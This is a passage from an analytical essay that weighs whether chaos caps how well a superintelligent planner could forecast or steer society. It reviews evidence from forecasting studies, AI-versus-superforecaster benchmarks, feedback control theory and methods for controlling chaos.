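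Learning error may have been large too. The teams had only 2,121 families to train on. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Collecting more variables would make this problem worse. Lundberg and colleagues think no existing expert knowledge could make up for the shortage of examples, and they doubt any ever will. But they do not estimate how large each part of the error is. The challenge therefore shows that the best methods of 2017 barely beat a simple baseline on these data, but not how much predictions could improve.

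These results are also a poor guide to how predictable countries are. Errors about individuals partly cancel out in a group, so an official who cannot predict one child's grades may predict a city's average quite well. The results are therefore a much bigger problem for a plan that relies on what one particular person will do at 15 than for one that relies on the average of a million people.

### Chaos in games

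None of these studies measures exponential growth in small differences. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, do, but in a model. Two simulated players, Alice and Bob, play the same game repeatedly. Each has 50 possible moves, with payoffs that the researchers chose at random and then kept fixed. The players learn as follows:

1. Each player keeps a score for every move. At each step the old score shrinks by a fraction α, the rate of forgetting, and the player adds what the move would have earned on average against the opponent's current mix of moves.
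2. The player then picks each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). A larger β makes the player favour high-scoring moves more strongly.

The two players settled into steady strategies when one's gain was the other's loss and both forgot quickly. When they had long memories and less directly opposed interests, they often kept adapting to each other and never settled. In many of these games, tiny differences in their strategies grew exponentially. A move could be highly probable for a while and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

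Chaotic play is more common in games with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) found that the range of conditions under which play reliably settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. This result is the best theoretical support for premise 2, since markets and international politics have many players whose interests only partly conflict.

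A more able player may still gain an advantage when play is chaotic. Galla and Farmer distinguish chaos by its dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. If the dimension is low, a careful observer could predict an opponent's next moves from past ones, so a better player could exploit patterns that ordinary players miss. If it is high, no realistic amount of data would be enough to predict them, and they conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that works from past play.

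How well the model describes people is uncertain. Experiments suggest that similar learning rules roughly fit human behaviour, with parameter values near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used games with few moves. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even when each player has only two moves, and raises the questions of whether real players learn this way and whether more sophisticated players would behave similarly. The simulated players also never talk, sign contracts or change the rules, as people do to make one another more predictable.

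### Forecasts over decades

Kosoy's suggestion to plan the slow processes first is useful only if some of them stay predictable for decades. Few records could settle whether they do. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review published by the funder Open Philanthropy, concludes that it is hard to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more, because many were too vague to score or too difficult to check, and few came with probabilities.

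Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) provides better data on shorter-range forecasts. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, the project ran for almost 20 years and asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as low, middling or high economic growth. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report that the experts did better than chance but struggled to beat specialists from other fields or a simple extrapolation of past rates. They reject the common reading that the project proved experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The experts were less accurate the further ahead they forecast, but most of the forecasts covered one to five years, so the data could not show that longer-range forecasting is futile.

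In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked some participants to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 all their answers could be scored. They forecast two things that change slowly: which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, and which would see their borders change. The score was the AUC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

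Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) give the scores in a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no clear advantage. These are some of the average 25-year forecasts for nuclear weapons:

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared and tested? |
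|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The specialists' lead over the generalists grew from 0.05 to 0.08. If 25 years were beyond the prediction horizon for these questions, the two groups should have done equally well. So the horizon depends heavily on the question, and for at least one important political question it is longer than a typical strategic plan.

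The evidence is narrow, however. Only three of the 23 countries acquired nuclear weapons, and it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely to do so than Ireland. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, rough measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think. Luck also contributed to the specialists' lead, which would have disappeared if Iran had tested a bomb and its neighbours had followed.

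The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary Tetlock and colleagues discuss, suggests that predictability depends on how regular the causes are. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for too many different reasons. Treisman adds that forecasting further ahead is not always harder. In his research, the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict in the long run than in the short run.

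Some errors in people's long-range forecasts come from faulty reasoning rather than the world's unpredictability. If the risk of a nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up, so a forecaster who did the arithmetic correctly would be more accurate.

A planner usually needs to know how the odds would change if it acted differently, which is harder than making these forecasts. Another commentator, Paul Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, welcomes a systematic test in place of hand-picked successes and failures. But he also argues, as Tetlock and colleagues report, that a government would learn far more from knowing what raises or lowers the risk of an Iranian bomb than from being told only that the risk is 30%. Scoring well on such probabilities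 does not show that a forecaster can tell how an action would change them.

### People react to forecasts

Unlike the weather, societies can change in response to forecasts about them. The philosopher Karl Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, while a warning of traffic jams can keep enough drivers away to prevent them. In 1963, President Kennedy projected that 25 or more countries might acquire nuclear weapons, but only nine had them by 2023, perhaps partly because governments shared his fear and signed a treaty to prevent their spread.

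This is a different problem from chaos, and a forecaster can sometimes solve it. Suppose a radio station predicts that a share p of drivers will take the motorway, and the share that then takes it is 0.9 − 0.8p. If the station announces 90%, only 18% take it, but if it announces 50%, 50% do and the forecast is right. Whenever the response changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true if announced. Finding it requires knowing how people react, which is a matter of skill.

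Such an announcement may not exist if people's behavior jumps suddenly in response, or if an opponent does the opposite of whatever the forecaster publishes. A planner can avoid this problem by keeping its forecasts secret, but its opponents will still react to its actions.

A forecast can also be used to control the outcome. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later Music Lab experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the songs' true popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This did not happen for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. The influence of early downloads makes a song's success hard to predict, but it also gave the people who controlled the counts power over the outcome.

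### Future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper made a more general argument against predicting history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The second premise rests on logic, since anyone in 1900 who had predicted the transistor in full detail would have invented it by doing so. Popper held that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results before it reaches them.

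This limit would exist even without chaos, and greater intelligence does not remove it. But it only rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, and a planner may need just its rough date or effects. An investor can expect batteries to become cheaper without knowing which chemistry will win. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions.

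The argument also concerns a predictor's own future discoveries, so it is much weaker when one party already knows what another has yet to learn. Tetlock's nuclear specialists were predicting which governments would build the bomb, which had existed since 1945, so they did not have to foresee any new physics. An AI years ahead of human science would be in a similar position when predicting human discoveries, but not when predicting its own or a rival AI's.

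## How much better than the best humans a forecaster could be

Premise 3 of the chaos argument, that skilled humans already predict close to the ceiling, was hard to test while humans were the best forecasters available. AI systems now make a test possible. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will turn out to be a "normal technology", predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that human limitations are severe in a few tasks, such as chess, but that in many others people are already near the limit because most of the error comes from chance and is irreducible. The writer Scott Alexander quotes the prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but has found no decisive refutation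 of this claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is hard to refute. It refers particularly to teams of trained humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools, so an AI that beats one expert working alone would not disprove it. They also do not quantify "meaningfully". If AI never pulls ahead, the cause could be poor training data or bad software rather than a limit just above human level.

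### Sports, films and elections

The best older evidence for a low ceiling comes from a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. *Prediction Without Markets*, by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, compared such markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films. The markets were only slightly more accurate. According to a summary of the same name on the blog Messy Matters, the Las Vegas betting market predicted professional football scores only 3% more accurately than a three-parameter model and 1% more accurately than a poll of fans.

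Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, applies this result to AI in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026). He thinks most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather. If a simple rule gives the stronger team a 60% chance of winning, he argues, even a superintelligence could not improve on that by much. He therefore expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next couple of years, but allows that this may not hold for a true superintelligence.

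Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that leagues design sports to be unpredictable. They use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a known winner, so even a large advance in forecasting looks small. Adding the quality of the two teams to a model that had used only which one was playing at home improved its forecasts by twice as much as the football market improved on the simple model. The film results have a similar problem, because the simple model already used the number of screens that would show each film and the number of people searching for it online, which is enough to separate a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

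Goel and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection by repeating the analysis on the 37% of football games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The typical error was 13.2 points for the Las Vegas market and 13.5 for the simple model, so the market's advantage remained small. This weakens Alexander's reply but doesn't refute it, because a salary cap also limits how lopsided such games can be.

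Alexander's better evidence is a comparison with geopolitics, which is evidently much more predictable than football. Guessing 50% on every yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower is better. The sports markets scored about 0.21, while the professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly geopolitical, scored about 0.12. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21 if every event had a 70% favourite, and 0.12 if every favourite were at 86%.

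The comparison shows that not all forecasting is like sport, but it does not show how much more accurate anyone could become. Forecasters can get some of the 0.13 without skill, because many geopolitical questions have an obvious answer, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that 67% of the yes-or-no questions in one Metaculus tournament resolved "no". Someone who knew only that figure and answered 33% every time would have scored 0.22. The professionals' remaining error of 0.12 might be almost entirely irreducible or mostly avoidable.

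### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Software generates half of each round's 500 questions from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half comes from prediction markets and forecasting websites and includes more questions about one-off events. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still held a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. They cited the statistician Nate Silver, who guessed that AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who guessed one to two years.

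*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

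A system built at the investment firm Bridgewater had already come close to this result. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 0.1076 on 498 ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters, a difference well within chance. In this system, several AI agents search the news independently, and a supervising agent looks up whatever they disagree about. A final step moves the answer further from 50%, because language models tend to hedge.

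Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams. The benchmark uses the median of several people's forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a team but none from discussion. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

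The second objection is that the market questions come with a recent market price, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows that, on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some referred to it in their explanations.

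Dominus then tested whether any of 527 entries had beaten the market price. 442 did clearly worse, and none did clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass an ordinary significance test on its own. Dominus thinks it fair to test them individually because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but Cassi's system drew attention because it topped the same leaderboard. However, the market was harder to beat than Dominus's description suggests. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the forecasters were shown, but the test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate.

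The market price is probably not the limit of forecasting accuracy. On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, the superforecasters did better than the market, scoring 0.083 against 0.100. Alur and colleagues tested an AI system on 1,610 harder questions, which they drew from 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology. The system did worse than the market, scoring 0.126 against 0.111, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone, so the AI must have found some information that the traders had missed or underweighted.

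Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that one founder told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believes him, but suggests that speed and diligence explain much of this kind of success, since an AI can check hundreds of small markets every week for mistakes that a skilled person would also notice. The founder did not expect to do it again, because the easy profits were gone. Such profits show that thinly traded markets contain errors, but they are weak evidence of how far anyone could improve on a careful team of superforecasters.

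### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus provides a fairer contest, because humans and AI systems answer the same new questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that would be settled by May. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones would not affect the choice. It then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast.

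The score for each yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. If they gave 60% to the actual outcome, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 59.8%. The average scores for each season appear in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

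| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This does not prove they are equal, because those figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction. When the professionals gave 60% to the actual outcome, the bots' typical forecast could have been anywhere from about 56% to 64%, which leaves room for a meaningful lead for either side.

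The humans still had slightly better individual scores. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

Metaculus also runs a Cup each season, open to anyone, with about 50 questions. In spring 2026, humans finished first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer Cup with 661 points, while the best human had 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville is a superforecaster who works with Preseen, but he cautions that these are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). By November, Alexander (2026) considered AI forecasters at least as good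 as top humans on traditional questions, as he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far. AI has matched a team of professionals but has not clearly outperformed one. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so the comparison is not purely between humans and AI.

De Neufville also gives a reason to think that forecasts could become more accurate than those of today's best humans or AI systems. AI forecasters still make avoidable mistakes. They cannot open some web pages that a person can read, they sometimes misapply probability, and they miss connections that other forecasters notice. They make up for this with the volume of their research. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and de Neufville says such systems can do in half an hour what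 would take him a week. If a forecaster with such obvious faults matches the best humans, fixing the faults should make it better than them, though the gain in accuracy could be very small.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander tries to put a number on the headroom. He uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Guessing 50% on everything scores about −20, the best AI forecaster about 30 and professional superforecasters about 35. Samotsvety, which he treats as the best forecasting team in the world, scores between 40 and 50. Each of his three estimates assumes that the best possible AI would improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before:

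1. If the AI beat the best humans by as much as prediction markets beat simple models in the 2010 study, it would score 56.
2. If it beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters, it would score 65.
3. The third estimate comes from chess, where computers can now give the best humans a head start of 2.4 pawns and still win. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he puts at about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals gives a score of about 85.

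He then imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. On average, the three ideal forecasters would give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

These gains sound tiny, partly because they are averages. Suppose a forecaster could divide the market's 50% questions into two equal groups, one whose events have a 64% chance and another whose events have a 36% chance. Of all the events that went on to happen, 64% would come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the forecaster's average forecast for them would be

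0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

An average of 54% is therefore what one would see from a forecaster who could tell 64% events from 36% events where the market saw only coin tosses. A trader with that ability could buy contracts on the first group at 50 cents for each dollar of payout and earn an average return of 28%. The same calculation for all three estimates gives:

| Basis of the estimate | Ceiling on Alexander's scale | Average forecast for events that happen | Equivalent split | Brier score on these questions |
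|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety over superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess computers over humans | 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 0.19 |

The market would score 0.25 on these questions, so the estimated room for improvement is between 0.02 and 0.06. For comparison, the superforecasters in Alur and colleagues' test beat a survey of the general public by 0.034, although on a different mix of questions.

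Alexander admits that the foundations of these estimates are weak. He guessed some of the reference points and relied increasingly on AI for the rough arithmetic behind the scale. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own record of its successes, and a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic. Using 40 would cut Samotsvety's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5 and lower the second estimate from 65 to 45. The third estimate depends on the same lead, so it would also fall substantially.

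There is also no strong reason to expect the next advance to be the same size as an earlier one. The first estimate is based partly on sport, which Alexander argues is unusually unpredictable. The third is based on a game without chance or hidden information, where only a lack of skill keeps a player from perfect play. Forecasting has irreducible error, and the dispute is about how much. The estimates are useful mainly for showing that a ceiling could be well above the best humans and still far below perfect foresight. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

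### How much regularity is left to find

Some critics object, without using forecasting scores, that the chaos argument proves too much. They argue that chaos limits a superintelligence to roughly human planning only if people have already found nearly all the regularity that a planner can use, which they consider very difficult to show. Without an argument for it, they say, one can only guess how much regularity remains, and there is no principled reason to be confident that little does.

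The objection defeats the argument that chaos alone implies a low ceiling, but it does not show that the ceiling is high. A defender of premise 3 need only claim that people have found nearly all the regularities that help in forecasting politics and planning around it, not nearly all the regularities in the world. Reeves holds a similar view. In AGI Friday, he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, but not at forecasting. He compares a superintelligence's failure to crush humans at forecasting with its failure to crush them at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. On his view, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about elections and wrong about almost everything else.

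There is some evidence on how much forecasters can still improve. The Fragile Families results suggest that the methods of the time could find little more regularity in those families' records. Geopolitics looks more promising. Alexander thinks that people in 2010 would have considered the level of today's professional superforecasters close to the maximum, and Samotsvety has since done better with more practice and better tools. Premise 3 requires that this kind of improvement is nearly over, and the forecasting record gives little sign of that.

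### A plateau or a crossing

The 2026 results fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the opposite one, because an AI that is about to stop improving at the human level and one that is about to overtake humans look the same when they reach parity. The trend after parity would tell the two views apart, but there is little data on it so far. The bots' improvement from spring to summer at Metaculus was far too small to distinguish from chance, and a team that has almost closed a gap would show only a small change under either view.

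Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. In July 2026, he put the rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale. At that rate, the best AI would go from about 30 points to 41 in a year, clearly above the professionals' 35, but would need almost two and a half years to reach 56, the lowest of his three ceilings. So results from the next year or two may well show whether AI stops at the human level, but not how high the ceiling is.

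Even a plateau would have more than one explanation. Systems that start from market prices and learn from human writing may end up close to human accuracy because they depend on human judgement. In Dominus's data, 77 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.95 with the market price, but this does not prove copying, because a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market too. A small AI lead would also have more than one explanation. Reeves expects one, and unless it kept growing, it would fit his view of the ceiling as well as Alexander's.

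The results also cover only the near future. The questions in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved within about five months, and Alur and colleagues took their harder questions from markets that closed over seven weeks. Long-range planning needs forecasts years or decades ahead. The room for improvement over the best humans could be smaller at that range, because more of the error is irreducible, or larger, because people get so little feedback on long-range forecasts that they have had few chances to improve. The few records of human forecasts that reach 25 years ahead suggest that it depends heavily on what is being forecast.

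Researchers cannot easily fill this gap by asking AI systems to "predict" past decades, because the systems' training data describes what happened. The problem arises even over short periods. Alur and colleagues tried to restrict their system to articles from before each forecast date, but estimated that 1.65% of its search results still contained information about later events. For example, an ordinary search for analysis of a share price could return an article that gave the answer.

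AI systems can make long-range forecasts, but nobody can score them yet. Alexander asked two systems for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7%, Preseen's estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. This agreement suggests that the AI systems can reason like a superforecaster, but it doesn't show whether a better forecaster would have estimated 2% or 30% instead.

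### Other kinds of question

Even over short periods, the tournaments test only some of the forecasts a planner would want. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Specialists in AI have done better than superforecasters on such questions in the past. When one group of humans reliably beats another, the losing group's extra error was avoidable, so superforecasters were not close to the highest achievable accuracy on this subject. But these questions all depend on the same trend, so a run of errors in one direction is weaker evidence than the same number of independent mistakes.

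Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win an election, are closer to what a planner needs. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and sometimes seemed not to understand what a conditional was. The experts Alexander consulted believed that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions in November 2026, and expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

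A correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to make a decision. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad. The forecast "if they win, the economy will probably do badly" would be correct, even though electing them did no harm. A planner wants to know the causal effect of the result, which is what would change if the result were different and everything else stayed the same.

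Researchers at the institute told Alexander that an AI might achieve this by combining many conditional forecasts. It would estimate the outcome separately for each combination of background facts, such as whether there is a war or a recession, and then compare cases that differ only in who wins the election. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. No human team would work through them all, but an AI could with a modest amount of computing. In this way, a machine might outdo people without being any better at a single forecast. At least one company already tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a fact that affects both the election and the economy.

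Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. The institute's solution is Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play it forward many times, then compare the decision's true effect with an AI's forecast. The real world is harder to predict than Freeciv, but Alexander hopes that accuracy will drop by a similar amount in both from ordinary to conditional to causal questions. No one has yet shown that it does.

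## Whether a good plan needs long-range prediction

Premise 4 of the chaos argument is that the value of a long-range plan depends on long-range prediction. This is true of a fixed plan, a sequence of actions set in advance and carried out without correction. A gunner cannot change a shell's course after firing it, so the accuracy of the shot depends on the calculation made beforehand. But most long undertakings allow some feedback control, which means repeatedly observing a system and correcting its course. A driver crossing a continent can watch the road and steer to correct for each gust of wind without having predicted it.

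### Ten days with and without correction

Suppose a planner wants to hold some quantity at zero, and any error doubles every day. The planner can set the starting value to within 0.01. Under a fixed plan, the error after ten days could be as large as

0.01 × 2¹⁰ = 10.24

Now suppose the planner measures the quantity once a day, to within 0.01, and shifts it back by the measured amount. Each correction leaves an error of at most 0.01, which grows to at most 0.02 by the next day's correction. The error never exceeds 0.02, even if the planner continues for years, and no correction needs to be larger than 0.03.

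The system is equally chaotic and the instruments are equally good in both cases. To stay within 0.02 for ten days, a fixed plan would need a starting error below 0.00002. To do so for a year, it would need one below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹², which is far too small for any physical measurement.

Feedback still requires prediction, but only over the time it takes to notice an error and correct it. If the planner in the example measured every five days instead of daily, the measurements would have to be 16 times as precise to keep the error within 0.02. If daily readings arrived three days late, the error could reach 0.16. Some social policies take many years to show their effects. A government that changes how schools teach reading may wait a decade to see the effect on adults, so it needs a ten-year forecast even if it watches closely. And some actions, such as starting a war, leave little that can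 be corrected afterwards. Premise 4 is much more plausible for decisions like these than for long-range planning in general.

### How much information control requires

Control theorists have proved, in the data-rate theorem, that a controller can stabilize an unstable system only if it receives information about the system at least as fast as the system creates uncertainty.

In the example, the planner starts out knowing that the error lies between −0.01 and 0.01. A day later, it lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Suppose an observer then tells the planner only whether the error is positive or negative. If it is positive, it lies between 0 and 0.02, and subtracting 0.01 returns it to the original range. That answer is one bit of information, so one bit a day is enough to offset a daily doubling. In general, an error that grows by a factor a at each step requires log₂(a) bits per step. When errors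 grow in several independent directions, the requirements add up, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). Directions in which errors shrink by themselves require no bits.

Real systems also suffer new disturbances. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study the equation

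Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ

where X is the error, Z a random disturbance and U the correction. They prove that the observer needs to choose from ⌊a⌋ + 1 different messages at each step, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number. If a is below 2, two messages are enough, so the controller only needs to know the sign of the error. With a growth factor of 1.5 and disturbances of at most 0.01, this keeps the error within 0.01/(1 − 0.75), or 0.04. At exactly 2, the observer needs a third message, because one bit a day only just offsets the doubling and leaves nothing to deal with the disturbances.

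The method also handles rare shocks of any size. The controller normally assumes that the error is within known bounds, and it periodically checks that this is true. If a check fails, it stops correcting and searches ever wider ranges until it locates the error, then starts to bring it back within bounds. This works even with a constant delay or a small fraction of lost messages. However, it requires a controller that can make corrections as large as necessary, which few real planners can do.

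The theorem also explains why feedback succeeds where forecasting fails. To forecast the example system a year ahead with no loss of accuracy, the planner would need to know the system's starting position to 365 extra binary digits at the outset. A controller needs the same number of bits over the year but receives them one at a time, after the system has magnified each one enough for an ordinary instrument to detect.

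Nobody knows how fast a country creates uncertainty in this sense, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how hard a country is to steer. The simple formula applies to linear systems, in which doubling the cause doubles the effect. In other systems, keeping the state near one point is a different problem from bringing it back there from anywhere. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that control remains possible when the growth factor changes unpredictably, which is closer to a government's situation. The theorem also supports the chaos argument in one respect, because no amount of intelligence can make up for observations that arrive too slowly.

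### Using chaos to steer

Sensitivity to small changes makes chaotic systems hard to forecast, but it also lets a small push have a large effect. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, recount a long disagreement about whether anyone could use this. Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann expected people to control the processes that were too unstable to predict. In lectures in 1985, the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, arguing that a nudge to a chaotic motion would only produce another chaotic motion.

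Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to do what von Neumann had imagined. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are cycles that it would repeat forever if it were exactly on one of them, but that it leaves after the slightest disturbance. Their method works as follows:

1. Record the system as it runs freely, find some of these cycles in the data and choose the one that performs best. In a chemical reactor, this might be the cycle with the highest output.
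2. Estimate how quickly the system departs from that cycle, and how a small change to some setting, such as a valve, shifts it.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to the cycle.
4. On every pass, measure the deviation and adjust the setting just enough to bring the next pass back.

A textbook model of an insect population illustrates the arithmetic. If x is this year's population as a share of the maximum, next year's is r x(1 − x), where r is a growth rate. At r = 3.8, the population jumps about chaotically from year to year, but if it were exactly 0.737 it would stay there. Near that value, a small deviation δx becomes −1.8 δx a year later, while a small increase δr in the growth rate adds about 0.194 δr to the next population. To cancel the deviation, the controller sets

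−1.8 δx + 0.194 δr = 0, which gives δr ≈ 9.3 δx

If the population is 0.01 too high, raising r from 3.8 to 3.893 for one year brings it to within 0.001 of the target. Without this 2.4% increase, it would miss by 0.018. Repeating such adjustments whenever necessary keeps the population steady instead of chaotic.

Ott and his co-authors write that chaos "can be a great advantage" where the method is practical. A small adjustment to a system with a stable cycle changes that cycle only slightly, so it can't improve the system's performance much. A chaotic system has many cycles, and its operator can switch between them without rebuilding the system.

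The system can take a long time to approach the chosen cycle, and the average wait grows as the permitted adjustments get smaller. Sensitivity can also shorten this wait, because a well-chosen nudge can send the system towards its target. In one case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), a system reached its target in about 10 units of time, when it would typically have taken 10¹⁰ without steering. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reports the first demonstration of such steering in a physical experiment.

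Ott's 2006 encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos* says that experimenters have used the 1990 method on lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions. The method needs a model of how the system behaves near the chosen cycle, a measurement on every pass, and constant access to the setting it adjusts. Noise must also be low. Occasional large disturbances knock the system off the cycle, and the controller has to wait for it to return, so the method fails if such disturbances are frequent.

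The model can be learned from data instead of derived from theory. In *Data-Driven Stabilisation of Unstable Periodic Orbits of the Three-Body Problem*, Brook, Bramburger and colleagues (2025) learned one from as few as 55 data points and used it to keep a simulated spacecraft on an unstable orbit with one small impulse per circuit. But they already knew which orbits they wanted, and they used the known laws of gravity to simulate the data.

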